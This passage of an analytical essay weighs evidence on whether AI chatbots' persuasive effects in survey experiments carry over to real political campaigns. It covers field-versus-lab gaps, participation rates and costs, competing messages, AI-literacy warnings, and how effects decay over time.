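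Some of that difference must come from unopened newspapers, because the home figure is an effect per person targeted and the researchers couldn't observe who read what. Delay may also have mattered. Among people who mailed back their answers within the first week, the gap shrank on three of the four questions where it had been clearest. They chose when to reply, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits Hovland's point about timing. Laboratory participants may also have guessed what the study was about, which is easy after reading four critical stories about a governor and then being asked to rate him. Jerit and colleagues expected such guessing to inflate laboratory effects most where the link between story and question was obvious, and they found the largest differences there.

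### Agreement about order rather than size

Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They began with about 80 papers and kept 12 pairs of laboratory and field experiments that researchers had explicitly set out to compare. They put the effects into a common unit and checked whether treatments that worked better in the laboratory also worked better in the field. They generally did, with a rank correlation of 0.73. *Errata on Coppock and Green (2015)* later lowered a separate estimate, adjusted for random noise, from 0.80 to 0.73 but left the rank correlation and the conclusion unchanged.

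This conflicts less with the newspaper study than it seems to. A rank correlation compares only the order of effects, so it would be a perfect 1 even if every field effect were a tenth of its laboratory value. Few of the 12 pairs involve persuasion. One compares mazes solved on a computer with times in playground races, and another compares the willingness of Canadian students and temporary workers in Burkina Faso to take bribes. Coppock and Green counted only one of the 17 newspaper outcomes to keep that study from dominating. Counting all of them lowers the correlation to 0.56.

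Selective publication could also make the agreement look stronger than it is. In Coppock and Green's example, which uses invented results from eight pairs of experiments, leaving two pairs unreported raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.76.

Mitchell (2012) compared lab and field results in psychology on a much larger scale, using 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Great Results in the Lab Hold Up in the Field?*, he found high agreement overall but major differences between areas, with by far the closest agreement in research on work and organisations. The high overall agreement is therefore only weak evidence that persuasion results carry over to the field.

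This gives some reason to trust an AI survey experiment's ranking of two models more than its estimate of how much either would persuade the public. But the ranking could also change in the field if the more persuasive model's replies take more attention to read, as 300-word replies do.

### What campaigns get for their money

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, on campaign contact such as doorstep visits, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate is that this contact has, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. They did find effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't just follow their party. Contact early in a general election campaign also sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately,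 but the effect had disappeared by election day.

That zero partly reflects how hard it is to change people's minds about candidates, since survey experiments on presidential candidates also find very small effects. For *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 such experiments during the 2016 campaign. They showed advertisements to about 34,000 people, who had every reason to watch, and moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The in-state tuition video had a much larger effect in the same kind of survey.

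Small average effects can still be worth paying for. Luke Hewitt and colleagues, in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), analysed 146 survey experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 of their own advertisements on more than 500,000 people. They used the testing company's complete archive, so disappointing results weren't left out. Some advertisements did noticeably better than others, and common theories of persuasion predicted poorly which ones would. A campaign that tests its advertisements first can spend its money on the better ones, although the archive doesn't show what happened when the campaigns ran them.

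Minali Aggarwal and colleagues measured the effects of a digital advertising programme in *A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment Shows How Digital Advertising Affects Voter Turnout* (2023). The programme spent $8.9 million over eight months on advertisements against Donald Trump in five closely fought states, and people in the treatment group received an average of 754 advertisements. The effects on turnout were small for so much advertising. Average turnout didn't detectably change, though it rose by about 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model classed as leaning towards Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. Because ballots are secret, the researchers could see who voted but not whether anybody switched sides.

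### Long conversations at the door

One kind of field persuasion, in which canvassers talk with voters rather than recite a script, has done much better. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla studied canvassers in Miami who spent about ten minutes with each voter. The canvassers asked voters about times when others had judged them for being different, and invited them to connect that experience to the treatment of transgender people. Among the 501 voters who came to the door, prejudice fell and was still lower three months later.

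Kalla and Broockman repeated the approach on a larger scale in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The effect on attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants lasted at least four months but was modest, at about 0.08 standard deviations. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of about 30 points, that is a little over 2 points. Conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. The ones that worked also included an exchange of personal stories, in which the canvasser listened without judging.

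These conversations are the closest human parallel to a chat with an AI, because both last several minutes and let the persuader respond to the other person's reasons. In Miami, people in the comparison group also came to the door but talked about recycling, much as the control group in a chatbot study talks about something neutral. Both designs therefore estimate the effect only on people who have agreed to a conversation.

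Chen and colleagues drew directly on this work, basing their chatbot's instructions on canvassers' training materials. They told it to listen actively, acknowledge emotions and build rapport through vulnerability. The chatbot moved an index of support for immigrants by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher explaining his own views moved it by 0.35. In this paid survey, a conversation had no clear advantage over watching a video. It might have an advantage in the field, where people can easily skip a video but find it awkward to walk away from somebody on their doorstep.

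That awkwardness may not help a chatbot, since people can close a browser tab without offending anyone. A canvasser can also tell a true story from their own life, which a chatbot can only imitate. If personal stories made the doorstep visits work, it is odd that the largest AI studies attribute persuasion to factual claims instead. The canvassing record shows that a conversation outside a paid survey can change minds for months, but it is weak evidence that a fact-heavy chatbot would do the same, and even weaker evidence of how large the effect would be.

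### Why one discount factor won't work

Direct comparisons of survey and real-world effects give very different ratios, so multiplying every survey result by a single number would not reliably give the real-world effect.

| Comparison | Survey or laboratory effect | Effect in ordinary life | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts learned, people likely to have seen the news (Barabas and Jerit) | 17 points | 11 points | about 65% |
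| Facts learned, the whole public (Barabas and Jerit) | 17 points | about 1 point | about 4% |
| Beliefs changed, people likely to have seen the news (Barabas and Jerit) | 7 points | about 1 point | under 20% |
| Newspaper stories, the five most closely related questions (Jerit and colleagues) | about 8 points | under 1 point | under 10% |

AI moved opinion by 13.9 points in the expert study. Applying these shares to that figure would predict anything from about half a point to 9 points. The first two rows come from the same experiments and differ only in whether they count people the news never reached. A discount therefore means little unless it specifies whose opinions it covers, what kind of outcome it applies to and how long after the message researchers measured that outcome.

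Survey effects may shrink by a different amount in the field for chatbots than they did for newspapers and television news. People can receive a newspaper and ignore it, or leave the television on while they cook. A chatbot conversation stops if the person stops typing, so those who stay are probably paying fairly close attention, and the effect on them may shrink less than the effect of a news story did. But far fewer people may start such a conversation than glance at a headline, which would reduce the overall effect more. Experiments that let participants choose what to watch get closer to measuring how many people would start a conversation.

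Survey experiments can also underestimate effects in the field. Barabas and Jerit point out that an experiment run just after a heavily covered event may find little effect because the news has already persuaded the participants. Lin and colleagues gave much the same explanation for their small effects on support for Trump and Harris. Scaling such a result down would make the underestimate worse.

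None of the older studies covers people who bring their own questions to the persuader. A voter who asks an assistant which party's tax plan would leave them better off has chosen the topic and wants an answer, and may come back the next day with another question. Hovland's audiences outside the laboratory mostly listened to their own side, which limited how far anyone could move them. That limit may be weaker if people ask chatbots about issues they haven't made up their minds about.

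## How many people would take part: exposure, cost and choice

A message can't change the mind of someone who never sees it. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller distinguishes receiving a message, which means both coming across it and understanding it, from accepting it. His theory starts from the observation that people differ a lot in how much attention they pay to politics.

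*John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout on the theory, explains that people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People resist arguments that clash with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. The easiest people to reach are therefore often the hardest to persuade, and many persuadable people aren't paying attention.

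Researchers can study the steps separately. *The RAS Model*, a study of the 1988 Canadian election, first examined who received the parties' messages and then who accepted them. Chatbot experiments with forced exposure measure only acceptance. In one of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, participants couldn't leave the page for the first 30 seconds, and the survey moved chatbot users on after 500 seconds. For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a short writing test to screen out people who couldn't or wouldn't write, then assigned the rest an issue at random.

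### From one conversation to everyone targeted

A simple formula combines the two steps:

effect per person targeted = share who take part × effect on those who take part

In the invented library town, multiplying the share of people who took part by the effect on each person gave 0.6 points for the video (60% of 1 point) and 0.2 points for the chatbot (2% of 10 points). To match the video, the chatbot would need 6% of people to take part, because 6% of 10 is 0.6. If only 1% took part, it would have to move each of them by 60 points.

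The formula assumes that only people who take part change their minds. This isn't quite true, since an advertisement for a chatbot can carry a political message of its own, and a participant may repeat the chatbot's arguments to a friend. Both would add to the total.

A campaign also can't adjust participation and the effect on each participant independently. Longer replies with more facts could increase the effect on each participant but drive away enough people to lower the effect per person targeted. The *Science* researchers acknowledge this trade-off, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

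### Two experiments with a campaign's alternatives

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate both factors and their monetary cost. They began with two survey experiments that compared a chatbot with videos. The first took place in December 2024, with 5,198 Prolific participants and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. It told a random half of its users that it was Nicole, a teacher in El Paso, and the other half that it was an AI. The identity it claimed made no detectable difference.

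In these conversations, the researchers told the chatbot to keep each reply under 60 words. It typically wrote about 260 words in the whole conversation, fewer than the AI in the expert study wrote in an average reply. The chatbot's effect initially matched that of the three-minute video of a teacher. Five weeks later, when about two-thirds of the participants answered again, the two effects still matched, at roughly 0.2 points each on the five-point scale.

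Three minutes is long for a political advertisement, so the second experiment, in March 2025, used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants, covered three issues and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The chatbot raised the share of people supporting in-state tuition by 20.3 points, and the advertisement raised it by 19.1. The chatbot raised the share opposing a $15 minimum wage by 12.5 points, and the advertisement by 9.7. For letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as, the chatbot raised the share of supporters by 6.0 points and the advertisement by 9.8. Averaged over the three issues, the chatbot and the advertisements won over almost the same share of people, and the advertisements were slightly ahead on the five-point scale.

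*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of seven newer models by three of the same researchers, concluded that chatbots had overtaken advertisements. But on in-state tuition, the average chatbot effect was 20.3 points, the same as the older model's. The gap grew because the advertisement's effect fell from 19.1 points to 13.5. This is weak evidence that chatbots had improved on this issue, and it suggests that an advertisement's measured effect can vary quite a lot between surveys.

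### How many people answered the advertisement

There are few published figures on how many people will talk with a political chatbot. Chen and colleagues collected some by running two small advertising campaigns through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The first, in February 2025, invited people to talk with a chatbot. The second, in March, offered them $1 to do so.

| Stage | No payment | $1 payment |
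|---|---|---|
| Accounts that saw the advertisement | 14,523 | 8,253 |
| Clicked on it | 650 (4.5%) | not reported |
| Took the survey containing the chatbot | not reported | 248 (3.0%) |
| Wrote at least one message | 55 (0.38%) | 102 (1.2%) |
| Wrote at least two messages | not reported | 73 (0.9%) |

Without payment, about one account in 260 (0.4%) produced a conversation, and only one in 12 people who clicked typed anything. The made-up 2% for the library town was about five times too high. The 0.4% is imprecise because it is based on 55 conversations, but the range from chance alone is only about 0.3% to 0.5%. If each of those conversations moved opinion by 10 points, the effect per person targeted would be about 0.04 points.

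Most of the people who took the survey never replied to the chatbot's opening line, although paying people roughly tripled the share who did. The line contained a greeting, the topic and a question, but no arguments. A count of people who "interacted with the chatbot" could easily include those who never replied. Of the 102 who did reply, 29 wrote one message and stopped.

A political campaign might do worse than this. A university ran these advertisements, and Chen and colleagues point to earlier research in which university sponsors got higher response rates to survey invitations than other sponsors. Better design could raise the rate, since these were cheap advertisements from researchers trying the method for the first time. A skilled campaign could conceivably get several times as many replies, but it would need about 16 times as many to reach the 6% break-even point in the library example.

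### What one persuaded person costs

Campaigns have budgets, so they care about the cost per person persuaded as well as the share persuaded. That cost is the cost of reaching one person divided by the effect per person reached. A low participation rate is tolerable if reaching people is cheap enough. The unpaid Meta campaign cost $199.74, or 1.4 cents per account and about $3.63 per conversation. Running the model added 5 cents.

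Chen and colleagues then assumed that each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, based on the five-week results of their first experiment. At that rate, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one supporter, so a cost of $3.68 per conversation works out to about $74 per persuaded voter. The $1 campaign cost $53 per persuaded voter, counting everyone who wrote at least one message, and recruiting through Prolific, at $2.39 per conversation, cost $48.

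For comparison, the researchers estimated the cost of persuading someone with a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. They assumed the same lasting effect of 5 points in a survey, then had to guess how much of it would remain in real life. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, which left an effect of 0.05 points per viewing. Practitioners put the price at $50 per thousand viewings during the 2024 campaign. A thousand viewings would persuade half a voter on average, so each persuaded voter would cost $100.

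Chen and colleagues' comparison of $48–$74 for the chatbot with $100 for the advertisement assumes that 100% of the chatbot's survey effect survives outside the survey, but only 1% of the advertisement's does. They state both assumptions openly and call the calculation a bounding exercise. It does not establish that AI persuasion is cheaper, and is more useful for showing how bad things could be if nearly every uncertain input favoured the chatbot.

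Changing one or two inputs reverses the result:

| Share of the advertisement's survey effect that survives | Price per thousand viewings | Cost per person persuaded by the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the lowest expert's answer) | $50 | $100 |
| 1% | $2.70–$8.10 (Google's figures) | $5–$16 |
| 14% (the median answer) | $50 | $7 |
| 14% | $2.70–$8.10 | $0.40–$1.20 |

Under the median expert's estimate and the same high price, the advertisement costs about a tenth as much as the unpaid chatbot campaign. At $7 per person, that chatbot would need a lasting effect of more than 50 points per conversation to compete with the advertisement. The advertisement becomes cheaper than all three kinds of chatbot recruitment once slightly more than 2% of its survey effect survives, and at least half of the experts said that 14% or more would.

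The experts may have been too optimistic. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest answer partly because experts tend to overestimate how well persuasion works, and the 49 field experiments on campaign contact are a good reason to take the possibility of very small effects seriously. But the experts estimated how much of a 16-point effect, measured immediately after viewing, would remain one day later. The cost model applied their discount to an effect that had already had five weeks to fade, so it may have counted some of the fading twice and made advertisements look more expensive than they should.

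The estimate is rough in other ways too. Its 5-point figure for human persuasion comes from the three-minute video, because the experiment with real advertisements had no follow-up survey. The text describes this figure as the lasting effect on support for in-state tuition, but the results table gives about 7 points for that question. The table's figure of about 5 is an average over three questions about immigrants and college. Using 7 would lower every estimate by nearly 30% without changing which method was cheaper. Also, a "persuaded voter" here is someone who came to support a policy, which may not change how they vote.

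The chatbot estimates are also sensitive to the assumed effect on opinion. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta, but they didn't measure how much the Meta conversations changed anyone's opinion. If the true effect was half as large as assumed, the unpaid campaign would cost $147 per persuaded person, more than the advertisement even on the assumptions most favourable to the chatbot.

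### Where more conversations would come from

A campaign that wants thousands of supporters also has to find enough people to talk to. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. If all of them had the conversation and 5% changed their minds, the campaign would gain 5,500 supporters in a country of more than 250 million adults. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people, and the researchers estimate that this would gain 21,000 supporters under their 1% assumption.

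Meta is harder to assess. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages and about 57,000 supporters. That total is higher than YouTube's, with nearly the same yield per person reached (0.044 points compared with 0.05). Although these figures don't clearly support it, their conclusion that ordinary campaigning is much easier to scale up is sensible, because neither total is likely to be right. The YouTube total would be 294,000 with the median expert's answer, and the Meta total extrapolates from 73 people to half the adults in the country. Platforms show advertisements first to the people most likely to respond, so the rate would probably fall as the campaign grew.

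Chen and colleagues limit this judgement to early 2025, and say in their abstract that it could change if models improve or if people become easier to bring into conversations. A chatbot twice as persuasive would halve the cost per supporter, from $74 to $37, but more than 99% of the people who saw the invitation would still not have a conversation. The 2026 comparison updated the estimates of persuasion but not the cost model, so the newer models have no published cost per supporter.

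### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that online content in general differs far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. The first step in working out which posts, advertisements or chatbots had the most influence is therefore to find out which reached the most people.

Reach can vary much more than persuasiveness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a typical post reaches 10,000 people and moves each by 1 point. An unusually persuasive post that moved the same number of people by 3 points would have three times the influence, while a typical post that reached a million people would have a hundred times the influence. The chatbot research shows a similar contrast. In the 2026 comparison, the most persuasive of the newer models converted about 1.6 times as many people as the least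 persuasive one. YouTube's monthly audience in the cost model is about 380 times as large as Prolific's pool of Americans.

Tappin likewise regards getting people's attention as the larger obstacle to mass persuasion by chatbots, because people are busy and mostly not very interested in politics. Most studies use conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, and he thinks the people willing to have one may be a small fraction of those willing to watch a 15- or 30-second advertisement. The Meta figures support him, although nobody has offered the same people a choice between a conversation and an advertisement.

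The argument is less useful for deciding how to spend a campaign's money. Some content reaches a hundred times more people than other content because of luck, a celebrity or a huge budget, and a small campaign can't arrange any of these. But it can test ten messages and use the best one. If that makes its advertising 50% more persuasive for the price of a survey, testing is an excellent investment, even though exposure explains far more of the differences between online posts.

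It also concerns mass persuasion specifically. A lobbyist who needs to convince one committee chair gains nothing from reaching a million other people. In a close election, a few thousand undecided voters in one region can matter more than a much larger audience elsewhere, so anyone who can identify those voters and get them talking has good reason to care about the quality of the conversation.

### When the audience is already there

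People who already use AI assistants don't need to be drawn into a conversation by advertising. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok in March 2025. If 1% of them (an invented share) discussed a political issue on a given day, there would be 1.2 million such conversations, slightly more than the whole Meta campaign would produce by advertising to 130 million Americans.

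Unlike the chatbots in the experiments, the assistants in these conversations aren't instructed to persuade anyone, so their average effect in any one direction may be close to zero. But with so many users, even a small effect could matter. Suppose 40% of adults used an assistant whose answers shifted their views on some issue by a tenth of a point. Averaged over all adults, the effect would be 0.04 points, about the same as that of a campaign chatbot with a 10-point effect on its users and the participation rate of the unpaid Meta campaign. None of the experiments described so far could detect a shift of a tenth of a point.

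The exposure argument therefore still holds, but its practical implication depends on who is trying to persuade. Campaigns would struggle to get people into long conversations, which is reassuring. But a company that runs a popular assistant, or anyone who gains control of one, already has people's attention. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* warns that malicious actors could take over systems that people have come to rely on for political information.

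Repeated use could also matter. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that a study of social media or television usually changes only a few percent of a person's lifetime exposure to media, so total exposure could have much more influence than any study finds. The same could be true of an assistant someone consults every day for years. But small effects don't necessarily add up, since the hundredth answer may repeat the first. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) write that academics and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media accumulate, and they treat this as an assumption that needs examining.

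The effect also depends on what people would have done without the assistant. Tappin describes experiments in which people explored crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT or with an ordinary internet search. Both groups ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did neither, and the researchers detected no difference between the two. If assistants mostly replace searches that would have led to similar beliefs, there may be little net change even with a hundred million users. An assistant deliberately tilted toward one view could still change beliefs, because the search it replaced wouldn't have had that tilt.

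Measuring this properly would require experiments with assistants behaving as they normally do. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a benchmark for the influence of language models used as assistants and thought partners. Much of the paper concerns how to tell beneficial from harmful influence in a way that people with different politics could accept. This is harder for an assistant than for a campaign chatbot, since users often want the assistant to change their minds when they are wrong.

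### Are willing people easier to persuade?

The calculations so far assume that a conversation would move volunteers as much as it moves paid participants. Zaller's theory gives a reason to doubt this. People who click on a political advertisement are probably more interested in politics than average, and so better at spotting and resisting arguments against their own side. Many will also already agree with the campaign, which leaves little to change. But volunteers may also be curious or undecided, which should make them easier to persuade.

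Forced exposure can't settle the matter, because it averages over people who would have taken part anyway and people who wouldn't:

average effect = share of willing people × effect on them + share of unwilling people × effect on them

When few people would choose to have a conversation with an AI, the average effect in a survey experiment almost entirely reflects people who would not. Suppose the average effect is 10 points and 2% of participants would have chosen the conversation. If the effect on that 2% is 3 points, the effect on everyone else must be 10.1. If it is 20 points, the effect on everyone else must be 9.8. The survey average is the same in both cases, but the result of a campaign that reaches only those willing people would be nearly seven times larger in the second.

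Researchers who study partisan television have found ways to separate people who would choose to watch political shows from people who prefer entertainment. In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson let some participants switch from political shows to entertainment, and the political shows had less influence when people could switch away. In experiments that asked about viewing preferences first, people who preferred entertainment reacted more strongly to the political shows than people who would have chosen to watch them.

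*Persuading the Enemy* (De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, 2019) combined free choice and forced exposure in one design. In this design, researchers first ask everyone what they would like to watch, then randomly let some people choose and assign the others a programme. Among people who said they would choose a partisan channel, researchers can compare those who had to watch it with those who had to watch something else. This gives the channel's effect on people who would choose to watch it. The same comparison among everyone else gives its effect on people who would normally avoid it. Researchers can use the free-choice group to check whether people watch what they said they would.

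De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues found that partisan media could polarize both its regular viewers and people who wouldn't normally watch it. Media from the opposing side could also narrow the existing gap between the two audiences. The effect on people who wouldn't choose to watch matters when they see the message anyway, such as on a television in a waiting room. A rough equivalent for AI would be an assistant that brings up politics while helping with something else.

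Applying these results to chatbots requires some guesswork, since choosing a channel is a habit that often goes with party loyalty, and talking with a chatbot may not be. How people come to use the chatbot probably matters a great deal. Someone who clicks on a campaign's advertisement knows that the campaign wants something from them, while someone who asks an assistant to explain a ballot measure has no particular reason to be on guard. I expect campaign chatbots to have smaller effects on people who choose to use them than surveys suggest, but I am much less sure about assistants.

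Being open about the purpose of a conversation could reduce both factors in the formula. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the disclosure that reduced persuasion was a card shown before the chat that included the chatbot's exact instructions. The researchers chose issues on which chatbots had previously been especially persuasive. But everyone in the study had the conversation, so the study didn't measure how many people would have closed the window after reading the card.

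*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) looks more directly at how people feel about such an approach. It asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a human campaigner or an AI campaign chatbot had contacted them about an issue. In the persuasive versions, the campaign disagreed with them and adapted its arguments to what they said. The study reports that people viewed contact less favourably when it was persuasive and, separately, when it came from an AI. Opinions about an imagined message are a poor guide to how many people would answer a real one, but they give campaigns little reason to expect openly labelled chatbots to be popular.

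The effect on volunteers would be fairly easy to measure by recruiting them first and then randomly giving them either a persuasive chatbot or one that talks about gardening. Canvassing experiments do the same with people who have already opened the door. About 800 conversations would be enough to detect a 10-point effect four times out of five, at a cost of roughly $3,000 on Meta. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 3,100 conversations and $12,000. Some volunteers would leave before the final question, which would raise the cost, but recruiting even twice as many would cost about as much as ten thousand conversations on Prolific. Sending links to half of a population and comparing it with the other half would be impractical, because at the participation rate of the unpaid Meta campaign, detecting a 10-point effect on users would take more than 50 million people.

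## Opposing messages and fading over time

After a persuasion experiment, participants go back to news, advertisements and arguments with friends, some of which will contradict the chatbot. They also forget some of what it told them. Most survey experiments measure opinion within minutes of the chatbot's last reply, before any of this can happen, and nobody in the study argues for the other side.

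### Hearing both sides

Dennis Chong and James Druckman, two American political scientists, studied competing messages in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). In one experiment, they randomly varied which arguments participants read about a proposal to limit urban sprawl. Other people had already rated the strength of various arguments. They rated protecting open space as a strong argument for the proposal and economic cost as a strong argument against it, and each side also had a weak argument.

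A strong argument changed opinions when it went unanswered. When participants read strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out. Repeating an argument was much less persuasive than using a better one, and a weak argument set against a strong one could push people away from the side it supported.

Suppose the tax's opponents in the library town build their own chatbot, which lowers support by 8 points. If the effects simply add up, a voter who talks with both chatbots will end up 2 points more favourable than a voter who talks with neither. A survey that tests only the supporters' chatbot will still find a 10-point gain, which greatly overstates how far opinion will move in a contested campaign. But the supporters' chatbot still has a large effect, because without it these voters would have moved 8 points against the tax.

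In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman ran two experiments in which people received opposing messages either together or separated by days or weeks. Messages that arrived together again cancelled each other out. When they arrived separately, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the earlier one's effect had faded. But people who thought carefully about the issue as they received the messages tended to keep the opinion they had formed first.

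Two equally persuasive chatbots could therefore still leave one side ahead. If one chatbot raises support for a policy by 10 points in September and 4 of those points remain in October, a rival that then lowers support by 10 points leaves it 6 points below where it started. If the rival had gone first, support would end up 6 points above where it started.

Rival campaigns' chatbots can cancel each other out only if the same person talks with both, which would be rare. If each campaign matched the one-in-260 participation rate of the unpaid campaign by Chen and colleagues, and people's choices to talk with each chatbot were independent, about one person in 70,000 would talk with both. The real share would be higher, because people who talk about politics with one chatbot are more likely to do so with another. Still, most of the messages opposing a campaign's chatbot would come from advertisements,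 journalists and other people.

None of the large experiments described so far had the same participants talk with AI persuaders on both sides of an issue. Lin and colleagues used chatbots that argued for rival candidates, but each participant talked with only one. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a much smaller study, comes closer. Its 83 participants talked with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, one that reinforced their view, or a balanced one. Of those who talked with the disagreeing chatbot, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% for the balanced one.

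This result fits the idea that hearing both sides reduces persuasion, but the evidence is weak. Each group had fewer than 30 people. Even among those whose chatbot agreed with them, 33% changed their opinion, so some of the changes in every group probably had little to do with the chatbot's arguments.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in which paid participants in Japan joined a conversation with two AI agents, one encouraging them to do something and the other raising objections. As the title suggests, people may go along once they see the objector give way. Participants could easily believe they had heard both sides when both agents were working towards the same result.

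Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a campaign relied on the same few AI models, the companies that build them could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

### Arguments people have already heard

One-sided experiments can also make a message look weaker than it is, if participants heard it before the study began. The simplest case is a message that works only once:

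measured effect = share of participants who haven't heard the message × effect on someone hearing it for the first time

If a leaflet moves first-time readers by 10 points and has no effect on a second reading, and 80% of participants have already read it at home, a survey experiment will find an effect of only 2 points. The leaflet has already moved the town by an average of 8 points, but comparing the treatment and control groups can't show this, because 80% of the control group has read the leaflet too.

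Brian Gaines, James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk pointed out in *The Logic of the Survey Experiment Reexamined* (2007) that researchers who find no effect may conclude that a message doesn't work, when it has already affected participants outside the study. In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012), Druckman and Thomas Leeper showed that earlier messages could change what an experiment appeared to find. They controlled what participants heard beforehand in one study, and in the other the exposure had happened naturally.

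Whether the smaller figure is misleading depends on the question. The 2 points are the right figure for deciding whether to deliver the leaflet again, but they would badly mislead a historian trying to explain how the town came to oppose the tax. Similarly, the small effects that Lin and colleagues found for Trump and Harris are a reasonable guide to what one more conversation could do late in a presidential campaign, after voters had heard both sides for months. They don't show how much those earlier messages had influenced voters.

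In the expert study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Prior exposure may explain the difference, because a chatbot that persuades by supplying facts has less to offer people who already know many of them. But people who know a lot about an issue also differ in other ways, such as how firmly they hold their opinions.

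Prior exposure could become a serious problem for monitoring AI persuasion by repeating the same survey experiment every year. If millions of people start discussing an issue with their AI assistants, many participants will have seen the AI's best arguments before the experiment. The measured effect could then fall while AI's total influence on opinion rises.

### Brief warnings about AI persuasion

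Opponents can also criticize the AI delivering a message. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) tested whether a few sentences about AI could make people harder to persuade. In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the view each person had just stated, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale.

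Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In the second study, some also learned which conclusion their model would argue for. Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut opinion change by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). Revealing the model's goal had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. The warnings didn't detectably reduce trust in AI, so they seem to have made people wary of being persuaded without putting them off AI altogether.

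The reduction looks smaller in points. Warnings lowered opinion change by 1.8 points in the first study and by a little over 3 in the second, for a pooled reduction of 2.1 points. People who got no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, so the pooled reduction is about a quarter of their shift rather than half. The percentages can differ because averaging the percentage reduction on each topic weights the topics differently than dividing one overall average by another. The 8.4 figure is also very uncertain, with a range of 0.5 to 16.3.

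The shift of 8.4 may also include movement that the model didn't cause. No group in these studies went without persuasion, and people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. If that explains some of the shift, the warnings removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion. Until other teams repeat the work, which hasn't yet been peer reviewed, between a quarter and a half seems a fair estimate of the share removed.

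Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them seems to matter more than telling them it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing persuasive intent lowered persuasion by about 6.7 points on a 100-point scale and made participants more alert to being persuaded. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI did not make them more alert. Chen and colleagues also found no detectable difference in persuasion between a chatbot that claimed to be human and one that identified itself as an AI. Laws that only require chatbots to identify themselves may therefore do little to limit persuasion.

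Warnings may also work less well outside politics. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a "Sponsored" label in shopping chats, along with a briefing that the chatbot would promote some products. These measures lowered the persuasion rate only slightly, to 55.5%. Shoppers may not mind a sales pitch much if the product looks good enough, but people have more reason to resist being talked out of a political opinion.

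In Orchinik and Rand's studies, people read the warning just before the conversation. A campaign wouldn't want to put a warning on its own chatbot, so many voters would see one only if a platform, a journalist or an opponent gave it to them, possibly weeks before they used the chatbot. The studies don't show how long the protection lasts.

### How much remains weeks or months later

Several research teams have contacted participants again to see how much of the effect was left.

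| Study and persuader | Time since the conversation | Effect at first | Effect later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, chatbots for US candidates | over a month | 2 to 3 points | about 0.8 points | 34% |
| Chen and colleagues, chatbot on immigration | 5 weeks | 0.363 on a five-point scale | 0.206 | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, three-minute video | 5 weeks | 0.349 | 0.196 | 56% |
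| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI on British policies | 5 to 10 months (median 10) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
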